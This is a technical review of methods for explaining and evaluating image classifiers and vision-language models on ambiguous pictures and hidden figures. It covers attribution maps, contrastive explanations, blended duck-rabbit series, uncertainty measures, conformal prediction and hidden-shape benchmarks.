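PIP-Net classifies an image by matching small patches of it to patterns learned in training. Its explanation shows the matching patches alongside training examples of the same pattern. In a drawing of a cheetah and an eagle, the patches for "eagle" covered both the eagle's feathers and the cheetah's fur, and one of the learned patterns included tiger eyes.

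ACE looks for features shared across a class. It cuts the class's images into segments, groups those the network represents similarly, and keeps the groups that most affect the class score. For birds, it found nothing useful in one example and the dots on the wings in another. In a third, it found a meaningless area and possibly the wings, but it did not find eyes or gaze in any of them.

The maps are supposed to show what the network used. The researchers count these results as failures because a person would not confuse a cheetah's fur with an eagle's feathers. But if the network's score for "eagle" rises whenever it detects a speckled texture, a map that highlights the cheetah is correct, and the error is in the network. Similarly, ACE should report gaze only if the classifier relies on gaze, and nobody has shown that a classifier trained on unmarked drawings does.

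Newen and colleagues prefer the maps from LIME, which hides different parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the network's output. They applied it to a drawing of a badger and a pigeon. For a network trained with arrows, LIME highlighted the arrow and the area around the eye, and less of the shared fur. They take this as a sign that gaze is useful, but a network relying on the arrow as a shortcut would produce the same map.

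### Testing maps on composite images

Testing an attribution map requires pictures in which the location of the evidence is known. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) put four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They applied each attribution method to one of the four classes and measured the share of positive credit that fell on the photograph of that class. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its credit evenly scores 0.25.

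Integrated gradients did poorly at the pixel level, where positive credit was almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did well at the network's last layer of spatial features, but so did integrated gradients at that layer. Much of the apparent difference between the two methods therefore comes from where people usually apply them. A confusing pixel map of a rabbit and a bear is also weak evidence that ambiguity caused the confusion, because pixel maps are often confusing even when the objects are in separate photographs.

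For one VGG network, blurring the pixel map from integrated gradients raised its score above Grad-CAM's. The blur window was 257 pixels wide, on a composite image of 448 by 448 pixels. A blur this wide works when each object has a quarter of the image to itself, but it would spread the highlighting for a small penguin across the whole horse.

Even this test has no certain right answer, because the network processes the entire grid. When two of the photographs showed different breeds of dog, features of one dog raised the score for the other's breed. A map that highlighted both dogs looked wrong but may have been faithful to what the network used, much like PIP-Net's patches on the cheetah.

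Rao and colleagues therefore made a stricter version, in which the network processes each photograph separately and gives each its own output, so no photograph can affect another's score. They put the same class in two opposite corners and asked for an explanation of one of the outputs. Integrated gradients assigned no importance to the disconnected photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, because it averages each feature's weight over the whole grid and so can't distinguish the copy that affected the output from the one that didn't. This is a real fault in Grad-CAM, and it could also affect an Ambivision drawing wherever the two animals share a texture.

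Other work has found that saliency maps often barely depend on the label. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) used a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. A standard method that passes the class score back through the layers gave the same map for both animals, while a version that contrasts the classes separated them. In *XRAI*, plain gradients mark the edges of both objects in an image, whichever class they are meant to explain. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found in *CASE* that many widely used methods produce nearly identical maps for different labels, on several networks and datasets of ordinary photographs.

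Newen and colleagues would therefore need a control like the one Takatsuki and colleagues used, with the same two animals drawn side by side. If the maps for "rabbit" and "bear" still overlapped, the problem would be in the method. If they overlapped only when the animals were merged, the shared lines would be contributing to the overlap.

The comparison should also cover the whole dataset, since a few examples can mislead in either direction. The boxes in Ambivision are too crude for this because the host's box will often contain the hidden animal, so someone would have to trace the outlines. The choice of score also matters. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) describes a map that gives each pixel of the main object a value of 1 and each pixel of a second object 0.8. The second object gets about a quarter of the total credit, but a common overlap score that keeps only the strongest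 pixels misses it entirely. Broader benchmarks offer little help with pictures that have two correct labels. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks, but uses each method to explain only the class the network predicted.

### When both labels use the same lines

A map for "horse" answers the question of what raised the score for "horse". To explain why the network chose "horse" over "penguin", a map has to explain the difference between the two scores. Dividing one softmax probability by the other shows that this difference settles the choice:

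$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{horse}}}{p_{\text{penguin}}} = o_{\text{horse}} - o_{\text{penguin}}$$

Applying integrated gradients directly to the difference between the two scores gives the same result as subtracting one score's map from the other's, if both maps start from the same baseline. Suppose the parts of a drawing contribute to the two scores as follows.

| Part of the drawing | Adds to "horse" | Adds to "penguin" | Difference |
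|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outline | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Horse's muzzle | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Penguin's beak | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

With all other classes ignored, the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.62 and "penguin" 0.38. The separate maps for the two classes look much alike because the shared outline accounts for 80% of the attribution for "horse" and 89% for "penguin". The difference map leaves out the outline and shows that the muzzle outweighed the beak, which is a good pixel-level explanation of the higher probability for "horse".

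The claim that pixel maps cannot explain such a choice is too strong for most of Ambivision, because the researchers selected drawings in which the two animals differ in eye position or gaze. Their best results came from circling an eye, and where the animals have separate eyes, a map could highlight each eye as a distinct patch of pixels. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Newen worked, says more cautiously that this approach "often fails" in ambiguous cases. It adds that such maps do not help people understand the choice when the classes share their features, but Newen and colleagues do not report testing the maps on viewers.

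A heat map cannot show how a network interpreted a true reversible figure such as the duck-rabbit. It has one number per pixel, and that number cannot express that the same lines count as a bill in one combination and as ears in another. Suppose these lines add 5 to the "duck" score as a bill and 4.5 to the "rabbit" score as ears. A map of the difference highlights them, but a viewer still can't tell whether the network treated them as a bill or as ears. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) report a related limit in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. On artificial data whose labels follow logical rules, none of the methods they analysed captured all the information needed for the classification in every scenario.

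This also complicates the common demand that maps for different classes should differ. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes measures that score less similar maps higher. These measures make sense for a photograph of a car and a dog, but a method that produced two clearly separate maps for the duck-rabbit would probably be misrepresenting the network.

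*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the subtraction to concepts instead of pixels. The method automatically extracts recurring visual patterns from a network and divides the difference between two class scores among them. It can show whether a pattern supports both classes, supports only one, or supports one and counts against the other. This could in principle distinguish a bill from ears, if the network represents them as separate patterns. It is unclear whether the method would find something like gaze direction, since a network may have no such pattern to extract.

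### Removing or transplanting the evidence

Testers can also check whether two labels depend on the same part of a picture. In *Peter Parker or Spiderman?*, Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2024) divide a photograph into segments, rank them for each label with integrated gradients, and black them out one after another. They treat two labels as separate if blacking out one region cuts the first label's probability to a fifth or less of its original value but leaves the second's at four fifths or more, and blacking out a different region does the reverse. If the labels fail this test and blacking out a single region cuts both probabilities to a fifth or less, they count as overlapping.

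In a photograph of a baseball player, blacking out segments that supported "baseball" lowered the probability of that label from 0.51 to 0.10, while "ballplayer" rose from 0.48 to 0.80. The two labels depended on different regions, though "ballplayer" rose because softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1. In a photograph of a dog, blacking out one set of segments lowered "Rhodesian ridgeback" from 0.63 to almost zero and "Labrador retriever" from 0.16 to 0.01.

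Mummani and colleagues interpret overlap as two guesses about one thing, which cannot both be right. That holds for the dog but not for the duck-rabbit, where the same lines support two correct labels. Their test could still be used to sort the Ambivision drawings by whether the two animals are supported by different parts of the drawing or the same parts. However, blacking out parts of a line drawing is risky because the network may respond to the shape of a large black patch.

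Copying part of one image into another avoids the black patches. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) takes an image of one class and a matching image of another, copies the highlighted region from the first into the second, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes accordingly. For Ambivision, someone could redraw a picture with only the penguin's eye changed, then copy the original eye back in. If restoring the eye reliably raised the score for "penguin" relative to "horse", and restoring an equally large piece of plumage instead did not, that would be good evidence that the network uses the eye. Redrawing the eye to look the other way would test gaze alone, with no arrow in the picture.

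## Graded series between two classes, and whether confidence registers ambiguity

A tester can also change a whole picture by degrees, from a clear duck to a clear rabbit, and find where the answer switches. Psychologists have long measured human perception this way. They show many pictures from the series, allow only two answers, and plot the share of "rabbit" answers against the position in the series. The plot is usually an S-shaped curve. It crosses 50% at the point of subjective equality (PSE), and the curve's slope there measures how sharply the viewer switches.

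The share of "duck" answers to one ambiguous picture depends on the picture as well as the viewer, since a drawing with a larger bill will get more "duck" answers from everyone. With a series that changes gradually from duck to rabbit, the tester can compare how rabbit-like the picture must be before different viewers stop answering "duck".

### Blending a duck with a rabbit

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made such a series with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. It uses CLIP to turn the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which then guides it as it removes noise from a random starting image. Hu and colleagues mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" with a weight $\alpha$:

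$$\text{emb}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{emb}_{\text{duck}} + \alpha\,\text{emb}_{\text{rabbit}}$$

They generated 300 pictures, using ten random starting images for each combination of five weights (0.3 to 0.7) and six guidance scales (2.5 to 15). The guidance scale controls how strongly the text influences the picture.

Twenty people saw each picture for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers excluded one person whose answers looked unrealistic. They also ran eight ImageNet classifiers on the same pictures. ImageNet has no general class for ducks or rabbits, so they averaged each classifier's probabilities over two kinds of duck (drake and red-breasted merganser) and over three kinds of rabbit or hare. They then ignored the other 995 classes:

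$$p_{\text{rabbit}} = \frac{\bar p_{\text{rabbit}}}{\bar p_{\text{rabbit}} + \bar p_{\text{duck}}}$$

A classifier gives the same probabilities every time it processes a picture, whereas people's answers vary. To get comparable data, Hu and colleagues flipped a simulated coin for each picture, weighted by $p_{\text{rabbit}}$, and repeated this to create 19 simulated participants per classifier. They fitted the same curve to people and classifiers:

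$$P(\text{rabbit} \mid \alpha) = \lambda + \frac{1 - 2\lambda}{1 + \exp[-\beta(\alpha - \text{PSE})]}$$

Here $\lambda$ allows for occasional slips, such as pressing the wrong button. The bias is $\text{PSE} - 0.5$, so a negative bias means the viewer switches to "rabbit" while the mixture is still mostly duck. The slope at the PSE is $(1-2\lambda)\beta/4$.

Suppose people have a PSE of 0.48 and a $\beta$ of 24, a classifier has a PSE of 0.42 and a $\beta$ of 32, and neither makes slips. Their slopes at the PSE are then 6 and 8, so raising $\alpha$ by 0.01 near the PSE adds about 6 percentage points to people's share of "rabbit" answers and about 8 to the classifier's.

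| $\alpha$ | People answer "rabbit" | Classifier answers "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 99.7% |

These made-up values are close to the real ones. The next table gives the measured biases and slopes for people and five of the eight classifiers, averaged over the six guidance scales. It also covers a second series of 300 pictures, from elephant to rabbit, which another 20 people classified.

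| | Duck–rabbit bias | Duck–rabbit slope | Elephant–rabbit bias | Elephant–rabbit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.02 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 6.1 |
| AlexNet | −0.07 | 5.2 | +0.02 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.07 | 7.7 | −0.01 | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | −0.07 | 7.8 | −0.03 | 7.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | −0.09 | 7.6 | −0.02 | 7.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | −0.06 | 7.6 | −0.04 | 6.5 |

In the duck–rabbit series, all eight classifiers were more biased towards "rabbit" than people were, at every guidance scale. The biases were smaller in the elephant–rabbit series, where AlexNet, the oldest network, was biased towards "elephant". Most classifiers also switched from one class to the other more sharply than people did. Stronger guidance made the switch sharper for people too, but mainly between the two lowest settings, where their duck–rabbit slope rose from 3.9 to 6.2.

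The slopes are less certain than the biases. Hu and colleagues report people's slope at a guidance scale of 5 as 6.20, which is outside its 95% confidence interval of 4.39 to 5.89. Most of their other slopes above the lowest guidance scale are also outside their intervals, so there is probably a mistake or a mismatch of methods. The weights were also widely spaced for such a steep curve. With a slope of 8, the share of "rabbit" answers rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 0.14, but the tested weights were 0.1 apart, so one or two points determine most of the slope.

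### Is the lean real?

The midpoint of the series depends on CLIP's embeddings and on how Stable Diffusion renders them. A picture with $\alpha = 0.5$ may not be half duck in any other sense, so it means little that people's bias was closer to zero. But the classifiers switched to "rabbit" about 0.05 earlier than people did, and that gap does not depend on the midpoint because both judged the same pictures.

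Ignoring the other classes is a bigger problem, as it was for shape bias. If a classifier gives the rabbit classes an average probability of 0.003, the duck classes 0.001, and nearly all the rest to "goose", $p_{\text{rabbit}}$ is 0.75, even though the top prediction is a bird. Hu and colleagues did test the classifiers on 120 pictures made from the plain prompts. Seven classifiers put every picture on the correct side and AlexNet missed one, so the classifiers can distinguish generated ducks from generated rabbits. However, that test also ignored the other classes, and it included no blends, where predictions outside the duck and rabbit classes are most likely.

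Having three rabbit classes and only two duck classes could also affect the lean towards rabbits, but averaging the probabilities within each group reduces it. If a classifier gives the rabbit classes 0.6 in total and the duck classes 0.4, both averages are 0.2 and $p_{\text{rabbit}}$ is 0.5. Adding the probabilities would give 0.6. The choice of classes seems a more likely cause. "Wood rabbit", "hare" and "Angora" cover most rabbits, but a brown female duck is a poor fit for "drake", so a classifier may assign some of its probability to other water birds. The elephant series has a similar gap, because it includes the African and Indian elephant classes but omits ImageNet's "tusker".

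Simulating the answers mostly affects the slope. If all ten pictures at some setting have a $p_{\text{rabbit}}$ of 0.7, a classifier that always chose the likelier animal would answer "rabbit" ten times, but the simulated participant does so about seven times. The classifiers' top choices would therefore probably switch more sharply than the reported curves. The slope also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score before the softmax makes the probabilities more extreme and the curve steeper, without changing the classifier's top choice for any picture. The 19 simulated participants differ only in their coin flips, so their error bars don't measure how much another ResNet-50, trained from a different starting point, would differ from this one.

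Even if the lean is real, it is hard to call it a shortcut, because nobody has established which answer is right for a blend, or whether both are. A duck's body with long ears might be neither animal, and a 50% share could also come from five pictures that look like plain ducks and five that look like plain rabbits. Participants had to choose one animal, so we can't tell these cases apart from their answers.

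### Ambiguous or merely unfamiliar

A classifier with a $p_{\text{rabbit}}$ near 0.5 might seem to have registered that both labels fit. The usual measure of how widely it spreads its probability over all classes is the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy of a classifier's output is 0 if one class has all the probability, 0.69 if two classes have half each, and 2.30 if ten classes share it equally. But entropy can be high even when an image doesn't have two correct labels. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, took the 300 handwritten digits with the highest entropy from a standard test set of 10,000 and judged only 18 potentially ambiguous. The others included invalid digits and clear digits that the network had trouble with.

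Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the picture aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image lacks the information needed to decide, more training will not help, and the system should report probabilities. If it shows an implant of a kind that was rare in training, the system should pass it to a doctor, who will not be confused by the implant. (The picture's share of the uncertainty is not fixed either. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that shrinking photographs of skin lesions to 28 by 28 pixels can make their labels more uncertain.)

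Weiss and colleagues define an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being its true label. This covers a blurred digit that is either a 3 or an 8, and a picture that is correctly both a horse and a penguin. The two cases need different scoring.

### Generating digits that are two digits at once

To test whether uncertainty measures detect ambiguity, Weiss and colleagues needed many ambiguous images chosen without using those measures. Their method, AmbiGuess, uses autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Given numbers partway between those for a 3 and those for an 8, the decoder can produce a shape that resembles both.

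In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, however, the path from 0 to 7 may pass through the region for 4. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. They also added a third network, a discriminator, which pushed the encoder to place the two classes in separate clusters with a gap between them. AmbiGuess draws points from that gap, favouring regions where a small step changes the picture a lot, so that the images are varied. The discriminator also estimates each class's probability at a given point, which provides a label such as "55% 3, 45% 8". For the test images, the two probabilities could differ by at most 0.25.

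The researchers made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits, and the same numbers of clothing images. Many digits came out well, including a 0 whose top edge also forms the bar of a 7. Others failed, such as an obvious 0 with a faint line inside that the discriminator had accepted as a 1. The clothing images often look like one item laid over another, because few real objects are halfway between a shoe and a bag. The researchers inspected 300 images of each kind but did not collect labels from other people.

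They trained four kinds of network, either on ordinary images alone or on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous ones. The table gives results on the ambiguous test images, averaged over the four. The last column shows a form of both-label recovery, the share of images for which the network's top two classes are the two intended ones.

| Test images | Training images | Average entropy | Top two classes both correct |
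|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary only | 0.73 | 32% |
| Digits | Ordinary and ambiguous | 1.22 | 95% |
| Clothing | Ordinary only | 1.05 | 14% |
| Clothing | Ordinary and ambiguous | 1.33 | 87% |

The networks trained only on ordinary images had an average entropy of 0.10 on ordinary digits, so they were less confident on ambiguous ones. But they usually failed to identify the right pair of classes, and much of the drop in confidence could be because ambiguous images were new to them. The networks trained on both ordinary and ambiguous images were familiar with both kinds, and they identified the right pair most of the time. Their entropy was higher than an even split between two classes would give, so they must also have put some probability on other classes.

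### What the uncertainty measures detected

Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 ways of flagging uncertain inputs, using the networks trained on ambiguous images. They scored each by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen problem image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four measures, with results for digits before the slash and for clothing after it. Adversarial images contain small changes designed to fool a network. The last column covers clothing images shown to digit networks and digit images shown to clothing networks.

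| Measure | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Wrong kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Disagreement among 20 networks | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Distance from training images | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

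Plain softmax entropy was among the best at detecting ambiguity, and averaging the outputs of 20 networks did no better. The distance measure compares a network's internal response to an image with its responses to training images of the predicted class. It is good at finding unfamiliar images but was worse than guessing at finding ambiguous ones, because it rated them as more familiar than real digits. This may be partly because images from an autoencoder are smoother and less varied than handwriting, and the networks had trained on thousands of them.

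The good result for entropy is also limited because the ambiguous test images came from the same generator as the ambiguous training images. A network could have learned to spread its probability across classes whenever an image looked like the generator's output. A fairer test would include unambiguous images from the same autoencoders and ambiguous images from another source, such as digits that people had drawn to look like two numbers.

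Photographs of faces avoid the generator problem. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a facial-expression classifier on a dataset in which several people label each face. The classifier's estimate of the uncertainty due to the image had a rank correlation of 0.66 with how much people disagreed, and its estimate of the uncertainty due to the model itself had a correlation of 0.59. The two estimates evidently overlap substantially, and either would help find faces that people label differently. The paper argues that a system needs both, because no single number can separate an ambiguous face from an unfamiliar input.

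### Training on the answers people give

Another way to make a classifier's confidence reflect ambiguity is to train it on how people's answers divide, as Singh and colleagues did. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human answers, about 51 per photograph, for the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained eight kinds of convolutional network on these photographs, once with the single original label as the target and once with the full distribution of answers.

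Training on the distribution raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10's other 50,000 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set that included zebras counted as horses. The networks' second choices also matched people's about 5% more often. Their confidence fell sharply when they were wrong but only slightly when they were right.

Some of this might have come from softer targets of any kind, so Peterson and colleagues compared several. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10, trained them further with different targets, and measured the cross-entropy against people's answers, where lower is better. These are the results for one of the networks, a VGG:

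| Targets for further training | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| One original label per photograph | 0.54 |
| Artificial blends of two photographs and their labels | 0.47 |
| The average human distribution for the class | 0.42 |
| The human distribution for each photograph | 0.34 |
| One label at a time, drawn from that distribution | 0.35 |

People's answers to the individual photograph helped more than the class average did. The last row shows that single labels work nearly as well as the whole distribution if they vary from one training step to the next in the same proportions as people's answers.

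Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. A 60/40 split between "cat" and "dog" usually means that people could not tell which animal a blurry photograph showed. The same split between "horse" and "penguin", for a picture of a horse with a penguin inside it, would mean that people noticed different animals that were both there. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) makes the related point that the spread of human answers measures total uncertainty and does not separate ambiguity from ignorance. A classifier trained on such splits would learn to output 60/40 in both cases. Asking people to tick every label that applies would distinguish the two cases.

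### Lists of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a list of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The tester sets aside some labelled images and records the probability the classifier gives to each image's correct label. With 99 such images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. If that is 0.15, the list for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A picture with "horse" at 0.6 and "penguin" at 0.3 would get both labels, but one with "horse" at 0.9 and "penguin" at 0.08 would get only "horse". If new images come from the same source as those set aside, the guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though its lists will be longer.

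When experts disagree, the coverage guarantee depends on what counts as correct. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studied a classifier for 419 skin conditions, using images for which several dermatologists had each ranked the possible diagnoses. The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier's lists would include the experts' top combined choice 73% of the time. But when they weighted every diagnosis by its support among the experts, the lists covered only 62% of the total. They then drew several labels for each image at random from the experts' combined distribution and set the threshold on those. This raised coverage to 73%, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

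Drawing several labels per image weakens the theoretical guarantee. The repeated images are not independent, so Stutz and colleagues can prove only that the error rate is at most twice the chosen rate, though it stayed close to the chosen rate in their experiments. Drawing a single label per image restores the full guarantee but makes the results more variable. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a different approach to the same problem.

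For hidden figures, the more serious limitation is that coverage is an average over all images. Suppose that 80% of the test pictures show one animal and 20% show a horse hiding a penguin, with half the weight on each label. A classifier that lists the correct animal for every plain picture, and only the horse for every ambiguous one, has a coverage of

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

It meets a 90% target without ever listing a penguin. Stutz and colleagues show a real case with overlaid digits in different colours, where a list contained only one of the two digits.

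The length of a list is also an uncertain guide to ambiguity. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to galaxies whose shapes astronomers classify differently, and found only a weak correlation between list length and entropy. Walls and colleagues concluded that the two capture different aspects of uncertainty, but the lists and the entropies came from different models, which may explain part of the mismatch. They also found it hard to get enough expert labels per galaxy, a problem that limits the method in any specialised field.

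### Disturbing the image

The obvious check for a model that writes text is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words, and see whether the answer changes. This fails when the model is confident. If it answers "duck" with probability 0.99, ten tries will all produce "duck" about 90% of the time, even if the picture looks just as much like a rabbit.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, add a little random noise to the image before each of the ten tries and leave the question unchanged. They group answers that mean the same thing and compute

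$$U = \sum_{k \ne k'} w_k w_{k'} d_{kk'}$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $d_{kk'}$ is how far apart two groups are in meaning. If six answers are "duck", four are "rabbit" and the distance between them is 1, then $U$ is 0.48. If all ten agree, it is zero. Other methods reword the question as well, but Ta and colleagues found that the answers then tended to group by wording more than by image, so those methods partly measure sensitivity to the prompt.

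They tested whether $U$ was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On AOKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the method reached an AUC of 0.78 with the model Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.70 for repeated sampling without noise. On VILP, where the wording of the question suggests an answer that the image contradicts, the same model's AUCs were 0.65 with the method and 0.54 with repeated sampling. For another model, Gemma 3, the two AUCs on VILP were nearly the same, at 0.665 and 0.660.

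Predicting errors is a different task from detecting ambiguity. A model that answers "duck" to the duck-rabbit is correct, so a good measure for predicting errors should give that answer low uncertainty, as it would for a photograph of an ordinary duck. Ta and colleagues call the VILP images visually ambiguous, but each question has one correct answer, so "misleading" describes the images better. In their opening example, a model answers "pouch" when the reference answer is "bag", which looks more like a disagreement about wording.

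They also tried to show that the method responds to ambiguity and not just to noise. The AUC on AOKVQA was 0.79 with noise only on the objects mentioned in the question or answer, and 0.75 with noise only on the rest of the image. The objects matter somewhat, but noise elsewhere predicted errors nearly as well, so much of what the method detects may be answers that are generally unstable. Running the method on pictures that people have confirmed to have two correct labels, and on plain pictures of the same animals, would directly test whether $U$ registers the second label.

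### Asking people about ambiguity directly

All these measures infer ambiguity from a model's answers to some other question. Gurari, He and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Foreground Object Ambiguity and Efficiently Crowdsourcing the Segmentation(s)*, instead had people judge ambiguity directly. Five crowd workers voted on each of 13,746 images, judging whether everyone told to outline a single object would pick the same one. Workers judged a pile of crayons ambiguous because someone could outline one crayon, several or the whole pile. They did not judge a flower ambiguous, though it may be equally tedious to outline.

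The share of ambiguous images ranged from 5% in a collection of horse pictures to 64% in photographs that blind people had taken to find out what something was. On 100 images that three people had also outlined, the votes correctly indicated whether the outlines agreed for 79%. In most of the mismatches, workers expected a disagreement that did not occur. Gurari and colleagues then trained a system to predict the votes from the image alone, and used it to decide which images needed outlines from several people. This reduced human effort by up to 47% without losing any of the variety in the outlines. The same approach could work for hidden figures if workers were asked whether more than one label is correct.

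## Finding shapes hidden in patterns and scenes

When a tester hides a shape in a picture and asks for it, there is one right answer, and naming something else in the picture doesn't count. Psychologists have tested people this way for decades. In the Embedded Figures Test, a person sees a simple shape and then has to find it in a complicated line pattern. The Hidden Figures Test shows five simple shapes and asks which of them a pattern contains. Every line of the target is there, but other lines cross it and extend its edges, so it doesn't stand out as a separate shape.

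### The psychologists' tests

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisFactor, a set of questions for vision-language models adapted from 20 tests in a standard psychological battery. It includes the Hidden Figures Test and the Hidden Patterns Test, in which a person looks for the same small figure in many patterns. Each question comes in several versions with different answers, and a model apparently has to get all of them right, so guessing earns less than 3% on average. Thirty-one university students answered a sample of the questions.

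| | Hidden Figures | Hidden Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Students | about 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 70% |

(The students' Hidden Figures score is worked out from their average over all 20 tests.)

None of the 39 models scored above 25% on Hidden Figures, and 16 scored zero. On Hidden Patterns, two of the models in the table did better than the students. The target in Hidden Patterns never changes, so a model may be able to check for it line by line, whereas Hidden Figures requires it to compare five candidate shapes with each pattern.

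A classifier needs a different kind of test because it usually has no class for a plain polygon. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides images for testing neural networks on 30 findings from psychology. One set hides geometric shapes in arrays of lines, and a program can generate more of these images from random polygons. *MindSet* also includes tools for comparing a network's internal responses to different images. A tester could use them to check whether a network's response to a triangle is closer to its response to a pattern containing the triangle than to its response to a similar pattern without it.

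### Building a scene around a shape

Newer tests hide a shape in a scene, like the village whose roofs and trees form a face. They typically use Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an add-on that lets a picture, called the control image, guide the generator alongside the text prompt. The prompt might ask for a village while the control image shows a white cat on a black background. As the generator removes noise, the prompt steers it towards drawing houses and trees, and the control image towards making the cat's area light and the rest dark. It can do both by putting pale walls where the cat is and dark trees around them.

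The tester sets how strongly the control image steers the result. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) used strengths from 1.2 to 1.4. Below that range people could not see the hidden content, and above it the scenes looked unnatural.

The cat then consists of gradual changes in brightness across the picture, while the houses consist mostly of fine detail. Blurring can separate the two. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels by

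$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. With $\sigma = 8$, roof tiles that repeat every 16 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, while a pattern that repeats every 128 pixels keeps 93%. With $\sigma = 48$, the larger pattern keeps only 6%, so too much blur removes the cat as well. Shrinking the picture has a similar effect, because each new pixel averages a block of old ones. People can get much the same result by squinting or stepping back.

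### Outlines made of scenery

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IllusionBench, a benchmark that hides object outlines, brand logos and icons in 11 kinds of scene. The object set's 6,864 images use only 48 outlines, each shown in every scene at 13 strengths. The researchers used only outlines that a model could name when shown them alone. They told the model that the picture contained a shape made of background elements, and asked it to choose the shape from a list that also included the scene names.

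Most models named the right shape in 10 to 30% of images, and GPT-4o did best in all three sets. Volunteers identified 96 to 97% of the shapes. Hemmat and colleagues advise against comparing these figures directly, because the volunteers had seen worked examples and the models had not.

Giving models worked examples did not help much. In further tests, five models still tended to name the scene when asked for the shape. LLaVA scored 98% or more when its only example showed the same shape as the question, but it was apparently copying the example's label.

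Further training worked much better. Hemmat and colleagues trained CLIP on five kinds of scene and tested it on the other six, using different outlines. Accuracy was 22% when they trained only a final layer on top of CLIP's existing features, and up to 73% when they trained the whole image network.

### The effect of blurring

Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory VQA*, hid digits, clothing, animals and short strings of characters in scenes. Some pictures hide nothing, and "no illusion" is one of the possible answers. The researchers tested each model on the original pictures, on the scenes, and on the scenes after a filter had blurred them and turned them grey. These are the accuracies for animals, where always giving the same answer would earn about 9%:

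| | Original picture | Hidden in a scene | Hidden, then blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 35% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 87% | 25% | 86% |
| CLIP | 100% | 43% | 85% |
| BLIP-2 | 100% | 33% | 94% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 14% | 51% |

Three people who each labelled a tenth of the hidden animals averaged 93% accuracy. Rostamkhani and colleagues write that, with a blur filter, BLIP-2 outperformed humans, but it would be fairer to say that it did about as well as people who saw the unblurred scenes.

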